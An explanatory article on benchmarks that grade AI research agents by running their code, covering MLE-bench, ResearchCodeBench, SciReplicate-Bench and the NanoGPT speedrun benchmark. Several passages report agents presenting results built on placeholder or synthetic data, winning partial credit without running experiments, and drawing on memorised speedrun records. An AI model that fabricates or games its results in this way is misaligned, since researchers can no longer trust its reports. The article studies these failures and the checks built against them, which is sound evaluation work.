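# Benchmarks that grade AI research agents by running their work

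## What it means to grade research by running it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so that people can compare AI systems on the same work. Since 2023, researchers have built benchmarks for machine-learning research. The AI system may have to write the code for a new method, speed up a training script, carry out an experiment or produce a whole paper. An execution-grounded benchmark scores that work at least partly by running it, rather than only having a reviewer read it.

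### Research agents and scaffolds

A language model on its own only produces text. To do research, it needs a program that turns the text into actions, such as opening a file or starting a training run, and feeds the outcome back to the model. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) calls this program a scaffold, and the model and scaffold together a research agent.

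*MLAgentBench* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2023) breaks the agent's work into a repeating cycle. The model receives the task description, a list of available actions and a record of its last three steps. It writes a short rationale and names one action, such as running a script with a lower learning rate. The environment carries out the action, updates the files in the workspace and returns an observation, such as an accuracy figure or an error message. The scaffold adds the observation to the agent's memory, and the cycle repeats until the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit on time or number of actions.

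The choice of scaffold can matter as much as the choice of model. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) ran GPT-4o in three scaffolds on 75 data-science competitions. The model reached medal level in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, which searches through a tree of candidate solutions, but in only 4.4% with OpenHands and 0.8% with MLAB. AIDE did better partly because it kept prompting the model for improvements, while OpenHands and MLAB tended to end their runs early, sometimes within minutes, although they had 24 hours. A benchmark score therefore measures the whole agent and is weak evidence about the model alone. *FML-bench* (2026) adds that agents usually come with their own code editors and other machinery, which makes it hard to attribute a difference in scores to a better research strategy.

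### The stages of a study

Suppose a researcher has the idea that a new optimizer (the rule that adjusts a network's weights during training) would train a small language model faster. The researcher designs an experiment, choosing which model and data to use, what to compare against, what to measure and what to hold constant. They then write the code and run it, which often fails a few times before it finishes. Finally, they conclude whether the measured difference answers the question and report all of this in a paper.

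A mistake in one of these stages affects the later ones. If the researcher tunes the new optimizer carefully but leaves the old one at its default settings, the conclusion will be worthless even if the code is flawless and the run finishes without an error. So it matters where a benchmark starts and stops. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent a research question and follows it as far as the conclusion, while *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) goes from a broad topic to a finished paper.

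### Reading the work, running it, or both

Grading by reading works much like peer review. A person or an LLM judge (a language model used as a grader) reads the proposal or paper and scores it against a rubric, a list of written criteria that for a paper might include clarity, novelty, soundness and significance. Reading suits every stage of research, including ideas nobody has tried yet, and it needs no correct answer to compare with.

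Grading research by running it requires an oracle, which is whatever decides whether an answer is right, such as a test suite, a measured time or a known result. Grading this way also requires a controlled place to run the work, because a script that works on one machine may crash on another that lacks a library. Most benchmarks use a container, an isolated software environment whose operating system, packages and files are fixed, so anyone can start it afresh in the same state.

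*ResearchGym* (2026) is an example of grading by oracle alone, with no LLM judge. The agent receives a starter repository, a description of the research goal and its constraints, and the scores of existing baseline methods. A grading program then scores the agent's workspace using the metrics from the task's source paper. The baseline scores are a floor, and the score of the paper's own solution is a soft ceiling that an agent could in principle exceed. Every task can be run on a single GPU in about 24 hours.

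Using an oracle, though, limits a benchmark to questions where someone already knows the answer or where a number should clearly go up or down. Many research questions offer neither. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) therefore took open-ended questions from unpublished conference submissions and had the original authors review the agents' papers. Such expert review is hard to scale, and the study covers two cases.

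Other benchmarks mix the methods. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), programs check whether the agent's results are correct, and a judge marks the quality of the research against a rubric. The final score is

100 × Σ wᵢsᵢ / (2 Σ wᵢ), if D = 1 and every bⱼ = 1, and 0 otherwise.

Here sᵢ is the mark on one rubric criterion, wᵢ is its weight, D is the programmed check, and each bⱼ is a pass-or-fail condition. The score is conjunctive, meaning it gives credit only if several conditions all hold, so good writing cannot make up for a wrong answer. The judge is itself an agent with access to the code, the output files and the run log, because nobody can tell from the paper alone whether its results are invented.

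### Why running helps, and where it stops

The argument for grading research by running it is that a working result is much harder to produce than a convincing description of one. A language model that cannot do the research can still write a results section in seconds, and the section may read just as well as if the experiment had taken place. A working result, such as a training run that finishes sooner, takes correct code, suitable data, time on the hardware and a method that does what its author hoped.

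Early evidence supports this. Chen and colleagues found that complete papers cost between $1.15 and $2.40 each to generate, but in 8 of 10 experimental tasks the coding agent's reported results rested on synthetic or placeholder data. Kon and colleagues saw agents earn partial marks for plausible answers without running the experiment. Even without fabrication, *rTaste* (2026) notes that judgments of research proposals can change once somebody carries the proposals out. Running the work takes more resources than generating a paper. A single agent could occupy a graphics processor for 5,400 hours on the 75 competitions that Chan and colleagues chose, if it made three attempts at each and used the full 24 hours per attempt.

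Running code shows what it outputs, but not whether the experiment was right for the question or whether the agent reported it honestly. Kon and colleagues point out that incorrect and even mock implementations can run without error, so a check that only tests whether the code runs will overrate them. A correct measurement can also mislead. In the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, an agent might match a human's training speed without reproducing the intended change, so they separately compare the agent's program with the human's. They describe reproduction as a necessary but not sufficient skill for an autonomous research agent.

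Running an agent's work reduces how much a grader has to rely on reading, but seldom removes the need for it. In the competitions of Chan and colleagues, agents submit a file of predictions, and the grading code compares it with the true labels. The file doesn't show whether a trained model produced the predictions or the agent filled them in from memory. The rules therefore forbid writing predictions by hand, and a separate language model searches the agent's logs for violations. Another program compares the submitted code with 50 public solutions to the same competition, and the benchmark disqualifies any attempt that is more than 60% similar to one of them. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) addresses the same problem in research papers by checking that the conclusions rest on actual runs as well as on a good narrative.

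### The first benchmarks, 2023–2024

Huang and colleagues presented MLAgentBench as the first benchmark for agents that perform machine-learning experiments. Each of its 13 tasks has a description, starter files and an evaluator, a program that scores the final submission. The tasks include improving an image classifier, training a language model on 10 million words and making existing code run faster. Most tasks take only minutes of computing. An agent succeeds if it improves the metric by at least 10% over the starter code.

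That threshold is simple but uneven, because an agent has plenty of room to reach it from a weak baseline and none from a classifier that already has 95% accuracy. The rules were also loose. *1GC-7RC* (2026) observes that MLAgentBench sets no strict time limit and permits pretrained weights, so an agent can use a model that somebody else trained. The best agent of the time, built on Claude 3 Opus, succeeded in 37.5% of attempts on average. It solved a well-known house-price task in all eight runs but succeeded in only 0–25% of runs on recent competitions and the language-model task. Some of that gap may be due to difficulty, and some may be due to contamination, which occurs when a task's answer is in the model's training data.

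MLE-bench compares agents with human competitors instead of using a fixed threshold. Its tasks come from Kaggle, a platform where people compete to build the best predictive model for a given dataset. Chan and colleagues started from 5,673 completed competitions, screened 586 by hand and kept 75. Kaggle often keeps its test data private, so in those cases they made a new test set from part of the public training data. They placed each agent's score on the competition's historical leaderboard and used Kaggle's own thresholds to award bronze, silver or gold medals.

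OpenAI's o1-preview with AIDE won a medal in 16.9% of competitions at the first attempt, a measure known as pass@1. With eight attempts the figure rose to 34.1%. To estimate such numbers, the benchmark runs an agent n times on a competition, counts the c runs that earn a medal, and computes the chance that a random draw of k runs contains at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

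where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. It then averages the result over all competitions. The doubling is a warning about how to read any of these scores, since a count of the best of several tries can make the same agent look twice as good. The human comparison has its own weakness, which Chan and colleagues acknowledge: many of the agents' rivals competed years earlier, with older technology.

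RE-Bench, which Wijk, Lin and colleagues published in 2024, moved closer to research at AI companies. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of the field, describes it as seven optimization environments with deliberately weak starting points, protected grading programs and human experts who attempted the same tasks. The benchmark allows up to eight hours per task and plots scores against time, which shows whether an agent keeps improving or stalls after a quick start. The survey notes that the 32-hour human result combines four independent attempts rather than 32 hours of work by one expert. It also warns that the best of several noisy scores needs a fresh evaluation before anyone treats it as a stable measure of quality.

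Newer models have long since replaced the ones that produced the scores from these years, but the benchmarks' designs have stayed more relevant. All three benchmarks give the agent a number to improve, which makes grading straightforward, but none requires the agent to reproduce a particular technique or defend a conclusion.

### Four benchmarks from 2025

The four benchmarks below extend execution to other parts of research. *ResearchCodeBench* (Tianyu Hua, Harper Hua and colleagues, 2025) tests language models directly on code for newly published methods, without an agent's cycle of trial and error. The speedrun benchmark times a training script. EXP-Bench combines an LLM judge with a run of the agent's code. MLR-Bench has agents run experiments but leaves the score to LLM judges, so its grading relies on execution the least of the four.

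| Benchmark | What the agent receives | What it must deliver | What is executed | What decides the score | What an LLM still judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ResearchCodeBench* | A research paper and code with a part missing | The missing code | The completed code | Tests, with each task weighted by its lines of code | Nothing in the score |
| Speedrun benchmark of Zhao and colleagues | The training script of one speed record, with or without hints about the next | A faster training script | The full training run, on fixed hardware | Time to reach a set level of accuracy (a target loss), relative to the human record | Similarity to the human code, as a side measure |
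| EXP-Bench of Kon and colleagues | A research question, an outline of the method and a repository with key files hidden | An experimental design, code changes and a conclusion | The agent's code, in a clean container, for a subset of tasks | The judge's marks and the code run, separately and as a conjunctive score | Design, implementation, conclusion and signs of cheating in the logs |
| MLR-Bench of Chen and colleagues | A workshop's description of a research topic | A finished paper; in stepwise tests, an idea, proposal or experiment | The agent's own experiments, on 10 of the 201 tasks | The average of two LLM judges' rubric scores | Everything in the score, with code and logs as evidence |

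## Grading code for a new method with tests

The smallest piece of research that a benchmark can grade by running it is a few lines of code. Programmers have long used tests to check code, and researchers have for years checked code written by language models the same way. HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems from 2021, was an early standard. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI coding systems, reports that frontier models now score 95% or more on it and that flaws in the dataset account for most of the remaining errors. Code for a newly published method should be harder to write, because a model's training data contains few similar programs.

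### From a paper to a coding task

To build a task, researchers choose a recent paper with public code, find the lines that implement its new idea and delete them. The model receives the paper and the surrounding code and writes the missing lines. A test program inserts the model's lines into the repository, runs them on prepared inputs and checks the outputs, usually against those of the original code.

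Suppose a paper proposes a new loss function, which training tries to minimize. The repository may hold thousands of lines for loading data, building the network and saving results, but only ten that compute the loss. To rewrite those ten, the model has to find the right equation in the paper, match the code's variables to the equation's symbols, and write code that returns the loss in the form the rest of the program expects. The test can be quick because checking the function's output doesn't require training a network.

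*ResearchCodeBench* has 212 of these tasks, drawn from 20 papers released in 2024 and 2025. It tested 32 models with greedy decoding, where a model always chooses its most likely next piece of text, so a repeat run should give much the same answer. The best models solved fewer than 40% of the tasks.

Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published scores for 2026 models. The closest thing to an update comes from *Benchmarking PhD-Level Coding in 3D Geometric Computer Vision* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which introduces GeoCodeBench, a newer benchmark of the same kind built from 100 functions in 2025 papers. GPT-5 scored highest of the eight models tested, at 36.6%. It scored 42.8% on general tasks such as converting coordinates, but 29.1% on functions that depend on one paper's method. GPT-5 is also a 2025 model, so these scores are out of date too.

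### Weighting the score by length

A plain pass@1 counts every task equally. ResearchCodeBench weights each task by the number of lines in its answer:

weighted pass@1 = Σ ℓᵢpᵢ / Σ ℓᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is the number of lines in task i, and pᵢ is 1 if the model's code passes and 0 if it fails. Take a benchmark with two missing snippets, one of 2 lines and one of 18. A model that passes only the short one has a plain pass@1 of 1/2, or 50%, but a weighted score of 2/20, or 10%. A model that passes only the long one also gets 50% on the plain count, but 90% on the weighted one.

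The weighting stops a model from earning a high score through trivial one-line tasks. But length is only a rough guide to difficulty, because eighteen lines may be mostly routine bookkeeping and two may contain the paper's central equation. In GeoCodeBench, all eight models failed a short, simple function that compares the logarithm of the brightness in two camera frames. They used formulas wrongly, passed in invalid values or made up code unrelated to the method.

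### Whether the models had seen the code

The answers to all these tasks are on the public internet, so contamination is a risk. To estimate it, ResearchCodeBench compared the dates of each repository's first and last changes with each model's training cutoff. Thirteen of the 20 repositories began after January 2025, the latest cutoff among the models, and none began before December 2023. Every model scored lower on the papers from those 13 repositories than on the full set.

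The drop may be due to memorization, since some models may have seen code from the other seven repositories. But the 13 newer papers may also be harder to implement, and with only seven papers outside the subset, one or two easy ones could produce much of the gap. Testing a model whose training data ended before December 2023 would help separate the two explanations. It can't have seen any of the repositories, so if its score also falls, the newer papers are harder for it. Every model's score fell, which fits a difference in difficulty at least as well as memorization, because memorization should help models with later cutoffs more than the others.

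The date check has limits. A repository's first commit (its first recorded change) shows when the repository began, but some of its code may come from an older project. The check also stops working as newer models train on later data. ResearchCodeBench's original 20 repositories all predate its release in June 2025. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives training cutoffs of August 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6 and January 2026 for Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives June 2026. The check therefore can't rule out that these models trained on the 13 repositories, and a high score from any of them would need other evidence that the model hadn't memorised the answers.

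Evidence from a general coding benchmark suggests that memorisation is a serious risk. *Vibe Coding* reports an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, in which every frontier model tested could reproduce either the official fix or exact details of the problem's wording. Models could also memorise public speedrun records. One remedy is to keep adding tasks from new papers, which ResearchCodeBench accepts from outside researchers. However, scores on the enlarged set can't be compared with scores from 2025 unless somebody reruns the old models.

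### What the paper adds

A task meant to test whether a model can implement a paper should become harder when the paper is missing. ResearchCodeBench checked this by running the models with and without the paper in the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, two of the strongest models in the comparison, scored up to 30 percentage points higher with the paper. Smaller models gained almost nothing, and some did worse, perhaps because the long document distracted them.

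The gain from having the paper is also indirect evidence about contamination. A model that remembered the code would have little use for the paper, so a difference of 30 points suggests that the strongest models of 2025 were reading the method and applying it on many tasks. The comparison is worth repeating on a 2026 model. If the paper hardly helped, the model might already know the code, or it might be good enough to guess the missing lines from the surrounding code.

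Li and colleagues added a third condition, with the text cut off after the method section. Most models did no better with the full paper than with this shorter version, and several did worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among those that scored highest on the shortened text. Qwen3-Coder and Doubao improved with more text, while GPT-5 scored about the same in all three conditions. The extra pages mostly report experiments and related work, which a person would skip when writing the function. A score on these benchmarks therefore depends partly on how well a model finds the relevant page in a long document.

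### Understanding an algorithm and getting it to run

In *SciReplicate-Bench*, Xiang, Yan and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at why models fail. Their 100 tasks come from 36 natural language processing papers from 2024 conferences. Annotators got each repository to run, moved the algorithm into its own function and prepared ten test cases from the original datasets. They also fixed the random seeds and replaced operations whose results vary from run to run. Each paper took about 12 hours.

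The main metric is execution accuracy, the share of tasks on which the model's function matches the reference output in all ten cases. That is stricter than the rule in GeoCodeBench, where a function that passes five of its ten tests earns half a point, so percentages from the two benchmarks aren't comparable. Three further metrics describe the code without deciding whether it works:

- CodeBLEU measures how closely the code resembles the original in its wording, structure and flow of data.
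- Recall is the share of the original's helper functions and library calls that the model's code also uses.
- Reasoning graph accuracy is a measure of understanding. The model comments on each step of its code, GPT-4o matches those comments to the steps of the original, and a program checks whether data passes between the steps in the same way. Complex steps count for more.

When models had only the description of the algorithm and the function's signature (its name, inputs and outputs), all of them scored below 10% on execution accuracy. Xiang and colleagues then gave them a scaffold with two agents: a paper agent, which searches the paper and the works it cites, and a code agent, which searches the repository and the web and runs the code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 7% to 39%, the best result, and the average across models was 23.5%. Most of Claude's gain came from the code agent.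 It scored 32% with only that agent and 5% with only the paper agent. Newer scores seem to be missing here too.

Yet even without tools, the models averaged about 73% on reasoning graph accuracy. Xiang and colleagues conclude that models can follow the logic of an algorithm but struggle to implement it. This may be true, but the comparison is weaker than it looks, because the reasoning score comes from a language model reading comments and the execution score from running code, and a model can write a sensible comment above a wrong line. The execution scores are also low because about 80% of the functions written without tools had what the study calls syntax errors, which make a function fail even if its algorithm is right. With both agents, the share fell to 25%, and most of the remaining errors came from using the repository's own code incorrectly.

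The study also found that reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, gained an average of 13 percentage points from the scaffold, compared with 21 for other models. The reasoning models searched the paper and the repository far less often. However, all three were o3-mini at different levels of effort, so the result may be specific to o3-mini.

Tools can even lower a score. *LMR-BENCH* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses 28 similar tasks from language-model research. GPT-4.1 passed the tests on 43% of them from a single prompt but on 32% as an agent in OpenHands. This result probably differs from Xiang and colleagues' because the single prompt in LMR-BENCH included the relevant code from other files, which the agent had to find for itself, whereas the model without tools in SciReplicate-Bench saw no repository code.

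### Correct code that fails and wrong code that passes

These benchmarks treat the original code as correct, so a model can fail because the paper describes that code badly. Xiang and colleagues compared each paper with its repository and listed the details missing from the paper. Typical omissions were a batch size, a small constant that prevents division by zero, or the way the program splits its data. When they added these details to the prompt, DeepSeek-V3's score rose from 22% to 47%. GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini gained only 4 or 5 points, so missing information explains a large part of DeepSeek-V3's failures but only a small part of the other two models' failures. Missing details might also cause a careful human to fail these tests, as they sometimes prevent people from replicating whole papers.

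A model can also choose a different but valid way to write the function. Xiang and colleagues give the example of cross-entropy, a standard loss function. A programmer can call the PyTorch version or write the formula by hand, and the two may give slightly different numbers. If they do, a test that requires an exact match will fail one of them even though both are valid. Benchmark authors can allow a margin of error, but a wide margin lets wrong code pass.

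Tests handle alternative implementations well when the mathematics fixes the answer. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 used different matrices to compute the same geometric distance in GeoCodeBench, and both passed every test. A grader who compared their code line by line with the original might have rejected it. Yan and colleagues observed this kind of rejection when they graded the same code with about three test cases per task, with an LLM judge and with human experts. Of GPT-4.1's 28 answers to a single prompt, 12 passed the tests, the humans rated 9 fully correct and the judge only 2. In nearly all disagreements between the humans and the judge, the humans accepted code that the judge had rejected. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the judge's bias toward code that resembles the reference solution.

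The three extra passes may be wrong code that three test cases were too few to expose. But the human ratings are also unreliable, since the annotators often called unfamiliar code logically sound even when its output was wrong. Tests also contain ordinary mistakes. The SWE-bench Verified audit examined problems that a model had not solved consistently over 64 runs and found serious defects in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Those were the problems most likely to have defects, so the rate for a whole benchmark should be lower. Still, as models improve, faulty tests will cause a growing share of the remaining failures.

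### Cheap to run, with the experiment already designed

Even with these errors, tests have a practical advantage over any reader. Anyone can rerun them with little effort, and the same code should get the same verdict. Anyone who disputes a failure can look up the input, the expected output and what the model's code returned. Building the tasks takes more effort because it requires hours of expert work. Li and colleagues reduced those hours by having an AI code editor propose the functions and write the tests, which experts then reviewed.

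Those expert hours also help the model a good deal. Before it sees a SciReplicate-Bench task, someone has chosen a method worth implementing, installed the software, separated the algorithm from the rest of the program, and specified its inputs and outputs. The original researchers had already decided which datasets to use and what to compare the method with. A researcher with a new idea has to make all of these choices and has no reference function to check the code against.

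## Grading reproduction against a measured training time

Some research can be graded without a reference function. If the aim is to make a program faster, a grader can run the new version, confirm that its result is as good as before, and measure how long it takes, even if the code looks nothing like anyone else's. In the Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark, Zhao and colleagues ask agents to reproduce speedups that people have already achieved in training a small language model, and then time the scripts that the agents write.

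### The NanoGPT speedrun

The speedups come from the NanoGPT speedrun, an open competition that began in mid-2024. Contestants train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on text from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. A run succeeds when the model's cross-entropy loss on a held-out part of FineWeb falls to 3.28. Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and 3.28 corresponds roughly to a choice among 27 equally likely tokens. Official times come from runs on one machine with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. Contestants can change almost everything else, including the network's architecture, the optimizer and the low-level code that runs on the GPUs.

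The first script took 45 minutes. By May 2025, 21 records had cut the training time to 2.93 minutes. Some contained new research. The third introduced Muon, an optimizer that developers later used to train much larger models such as Kimi K2. Others were small adjustments, such as the eighteenth, which lowered one constant from 30 to 15.

People kept setting faster records after the last one in the benchmark. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes how the record fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds later in 2025, partly through methods that nobody had published outside the project's repository. In an April 2026 history of the competition, METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, counted 77 records by 36 contributors and gave the best time as 1.43 minutes.

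### Nineteen tasks and their hints

Each record builds on the code of the one before, so every consecutive pair can become a task. The agent receives the older script and has to produce one that trains as fast as the newer script. The 21 records give 20 pairs, but Zhao and colleagues dropped one because the seventh record came entirely from upgrading PyTorch, the software library the script uses. That left 19 tasks. The agent may not change the data files, the amount of validation data or the lines that print results, and each training run must finish within an hour.

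The agent can also receive hints about what the human did, in three formats:

- Level 1 is pseudocode, an outline of the changes in code-like shorthand.
- Level 2 is a text that explains what changed, why it helped and what made it difficult.
- Level 3 is a mini-paper with an abstract, methods and results, which also includes pseudocode.

For the first task, all three hints describe rotary embeddings (a way of telling the model where each token is in the text) and a new learning rate schedule. DeepSeek-R1 drafted the hints from the code and the project's changelog, and people then checked and edited them, but at least one mistake remained. The text hint for the first task describes a rise in the learning rate from 0.0015 to 0.0018 as a threefold increase, when it is only 20%, so an agent following the hint could triple the rate.

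With hints, the benchmark tests whether an agent can turn a description into working code. Without them (level 0), the agent has to find its own improvement from the same starting point the human contestants had.

### The fraction of speedup recovered

The score for a task is the fraction of speedup recovered (FSR), the agent's cut in training time divided by the human's:

FSRᵢ = (tᵢ − t′ᵢ₊₁) / (tᵢ − tᵢ₊₁),

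where tᵢ is the training time of the old record, tᵢ₊₁ that of the new record, and t′ᵢ₊₁ that of the agent's script. Suppose the old record took 600 seconds and the new one 480, a gain of 120. An agent whose script takes 540 seconds has recovered half of the gain, so its FSR is 60/120, or 0.5. A script that takes 660 seconds is slower than the one the agent started with and scores −0.5. At 450 seconds the agent has beaten the human and scores 1.25. The overall result is the mean over the 19 tasks.

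Dividing by the human gain puts very different records on one scale, but makes the ratio unstable when that gain is small. The human gain is 816 seconds on the first task (from 45 to 31.4 minutes) and about 3.5 seconds on the last (from 2.992 to 2.933 minutes). An agent whose script runs 3.5 seconds slower than the one it received therefore loses 0.004 points on the first task and a full point on the last, though both tasks count equally in the mean.

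Such small differences are hard to measure because the same code takes slightly different times on different machines. In a later study, METR (2026) describes a contestant who reran a record officially timed at 86.10 seconds and got 86.74. If timings of a three-minute run vary in proportion, the error is more than a second, over a third of the gain in the last task. The speedrun's maintainers avoid this problem by subtracting the improvement measured on a single machine from the official record. The contestant's new script took 86.22 seconds on the same machine as the rerun, an improvement of 0.52, so the official record became 85.58.

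Zhao and colleagues instead reran every human record three times on their own cluster and used those times, which were close to the published ones, in the formula. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) follows the same principle in a newer grader, which reruns past speedrun entries on eight A100s, an older type of GPU, and times each script from launch to exit. Its times therefore can't be compared with official ones, but agent and human entries are timed the same way.

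### Two averages, two rankings

A mean over a few runs can also mislead when an agent is erratic. Zhao and colleagues therefore also computed the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. An agent that scores 0 in six of eight runs, and 0.9 and 1.1 in the other two, has a mean of 0.25 but an interquartile mean of 0. An agent that scores 0.25 every time gets 0.25 on both.

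Claude 3.7 Sonnet resembled the erratic agent. Zhao and colleagues describe its mean FSR as comparable to that of o3-mini, the strongest model in the study, but its interquartile mean was close to zero and below that of DeepSeek-R1. It sometimes wrote much faster scripts, but it also produced more crashing scripts than any other model, and the share that crashed grew as the search went on. The comparison of means also depends heavily on the hint. With the AIDE scaffold, Claude scored 0.34 and o3-mini 0.12 when given the mini-paper, while Claude scored 0.14 and o3-mini 0.41 when given the pseudocode.

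The better average depends on how someone would use the agent. A researcher who can run it many times and keep the fastest script cares about the occasional success, which the interquartile mean leaves out. The interquartile mean is more useful for someone who wants a dependable result from a single run.

### How the agents searched

Each agent had a budget of 20 search steps. In a step, the model edits the script, the scaffold runs it on eight H100s, and the model summarises the logs. Zhao and colleagues compared five ways of spending the budget:

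| Variant | Attempts from the original script | New versions made from a chosen script | Goes back to fix crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | All 20 | None | No |
| Tree | 1 | 3 | No |
| Forest | 3 | 3 | No |
| AIDE | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| Multi-AIDE | 3 | 3 | Yes |

In the tree and forest variants, the scaffold repeatedly picks the fastest script so far and asks the model for three modified versions. AIDE and multi-AIDE do this half of the time, asking for one and three versions respectively. The other half of the time, they pick a script that crashed and ask the model to repair it, giving up on a script after five repair attempts. Flat search makes independent attempts and keeps the best.

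With a single hint, flat search generally matched or beat the four variants that iterate, even though seeing an error message should help a model fix the error. Given pseudocode, o3-mini scored 0.40 with flat search and between 0.40 and 0.43 with the other four. With all three hints together, however, it scored 0.24 with flat search and 0.46 with multi-AIDE, which also had the best interquartile mean over all runs. The models of 2025 could therefore use feedback, but not reliably enough to improve their scores on most of the tests.

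### What the agents of 2025 recovered

Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the human speedup on average. Pseudocode was the most useful single hint and raised o3-mini's average to about 40%. With all three hints, o3-mini reached 46%, the highest average among the 100 combinations of model, hints and search method that included a hint. That figure is probably somewhat too high because it is the best of 100 noisy averages, and multi-AIDE had already reached 43% with pseudocode alone.

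Longer explanations often lowered scores. With the text hint, o3-mini scored between 0.16 and 0.26, depending on the search method, and with the mini-paper it scored between 0.12 and 0.25. R1 had instructions to put pseudocode into every mini-paper, so o3-mini probably had the information it needed. Zhao and colleagues suggest that o3-mini handles long prompts poorly. Single hints tended to lower R1's score below what it reached with no hints, perhaps because it tried complicated changes and broke the script, but all three hints together raised its score as high as 0.41.

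Missing knowledge seemed a likely cause of failure on the twelfth record. That record depends on FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool for writing fast versions of attention, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another. PyTorch released it in August 2024, possibly after the training data of R1 and o3-mini ended. Zhao and colleagues added material to the prompt from a blog post about FlexAttention, including usage examples, but the FSR of o3-mini fell from 0.10 to 0.06 and that of R1 from 0.09 to 0.07. METR classes this record as a shallow contribution, because the human had essentially moved existing code to a new library. The move still cut the training time by 30%, and the agents recovered hardly any of that speedup even with instructions.

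Agents also generally had more trouble reproducing later records. By then the script contained many optimizations, and a new change had to work with all of them.

### Building on their own code

Every standard task starts from a human's script, so an agent that fails on one record starts fresh on the next. Because real research doesn't allow this, Zhao and colleagues ran a cumulative test, in which the agent began each task with the script it had written for the previous one. They used their best combination, o3-mini with multi-AIDE and all three hints, and averaged three runs.

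On the first step, from the original script to the second record, the agent recovered about 60% of the speedup. On the next step it recovered about 20%, compared with about 60% when it started from the human's code. By the third step it recovered nothing.

Some of this decline is expected because errors accumulate. If the first script implements a method clumsily, the second change has to work around it. But the hints may also contribute. They describe the difference between two human scripts, while by the second step the agent was editing its own. A hint to replace a particular function is of little use if the agent's code has no such function. Repeating the test with hints rewritten for the agent's code would show how much of the decline comes from this mismatch.

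### Whether a matching time means a matching method

An agent given a hint about Muon could ignore it, tune the learning rate and recover half of the speedup without reproducing Muon. This hardly matters in tasks without hints, where any valid improvement counts, but tasks with hints need a second measure, in addition to FSR, of whether the agent reproduced the hinted method.

Zhao and colleagues used two. For the first, a separate model converts each script into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar pieces of code get similar lists. They then calculate

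distance recovered = 1 − ‖eᵢ₊₁ − e′ᵢ₊₁‖ / ‖eᵢ₊₁ − eᵢ‖,

where eᵢ and eᵢ₊₁ are the embeddings of the old and new human scripts, e′ᵢ₊₁ is that of the agent's script, and the bars stand for the distance between two embeddings. The value is 1 if the agent's script is identical to the new record and 0 if it is no closer than the old one, as when the agent changes nothing. For the second measure, R1 acts as an LLM judge. It lists the human's changes that affect speed and estimates what fraction of them the agent implemented correctly.

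Both measures tended to rise with FSR. For the embeddings, the correlation was modest but stronger when the agent had richer hints. Many of the gains therefore probably came from the intended changes, but an individual script could still be fast because it worked differently. The measures themselves can also be wrong. A one-character change that ruins the algorithm may barely alter an embedding, while a harmless reorganisation of the code may alter it a lot. R1 was one of the models under test and had drafted the hints, so it could misinterpret a change in the same way as the agent whose code it judged.

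A more direct check would remove the intended change from the agent's script and time it again. If the script is just as fast without the change, the speedup came from something else. This requires extra training runs, but for the later records those take only a few minutes each.

### Models that know the records

Contamination is a risk here too, since the records are public. Zhao and colleagues acknowledged this and pointed out that R1 and o3-mini failed to match the recorded speedups anyway. That argument was reasonable for those models, but it doesn't carry over to newer ones.

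In its July 2026 study, METR started some agents from the twelfth speedrun record, set in November 2024, and found clear signs of memorisation. When METR asked Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 about recent records, both could name specific improvements from later ones, such as value embeddings from the fourteenth. During a run, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would "apply known speedrun improvements" and began with value embeddings. GPT-5.5 did not mention remembering any records, but its changes closely resembled three later ones. METR left these runs out of its results.

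The 19 tasks end with a record from May 2025, and the training data of all three models runs to December 2025 or later, so a high score without hints could now come largely from recall. Recall would inflate scores with hints less, because the agent already has the main idea, although a model that remembered the exact code would still have an advantage. The similarity measures can't distinguish a memorised answer from a faithful reproduction, because both would be very close to the human's code.

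### Newer models, later starting points

This may be one reason why there seem to be no FSR scores for 2026 models on the original 19 tasks. Researchers have instead had newer agents work on other versions of the competition or on its later stages, where nobody can give a hint because nobody has the answer yet.

METR started six agents from record 78, a script from March 2026 that trains a model in 85.56 seconds. It questioned the models about later records and found no knowledge of any. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days. METR then did at least 40 reruns of every script with a claimed improvement. The gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were timing noise. Opus 4.8 made a real improvement of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 made one of about 1%.

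Those numbers are small, but so are the gains from human records at this stage. METR interviewed two prolific contestants, who estimated that six of their records had taken about 140 hours and cut the training time by 9.8% in total. From this and other evidence, METR estimated that a 1% improvement costs $2,500 in human labour. At that price, Opus 4.8 was better value than a person for budgets up to about $3,300, and a person was better value above that. The crossover depends heavily on this estimate. It falls to $120 if a 1% improvement costs $1,000, and rises to $14,400 if it costs $10,000.

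The speedrun's maintainer also reviewed the agents' changes and judged about 70% of them fit to merge into the project. He liked GPT-5.5's rewrite of the data-loading code, which the model arrived at by measuring where each training step spent its time. He rejected some changes as too closely fitted to the exact target, such as freezing part of the network once the loss was almost at 3.28. Most of the rest tuned settings, which he thought would be less useful for other models.

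*NanoGPT-Bench*, a test by the developer Intology, found a similar pattern. Coding agents recovered 9.3% of the progress humans had made and used most of their compute for tuning. They rarely tried new algorithms, and some discussed an algorithmic change but avoided implementing it.

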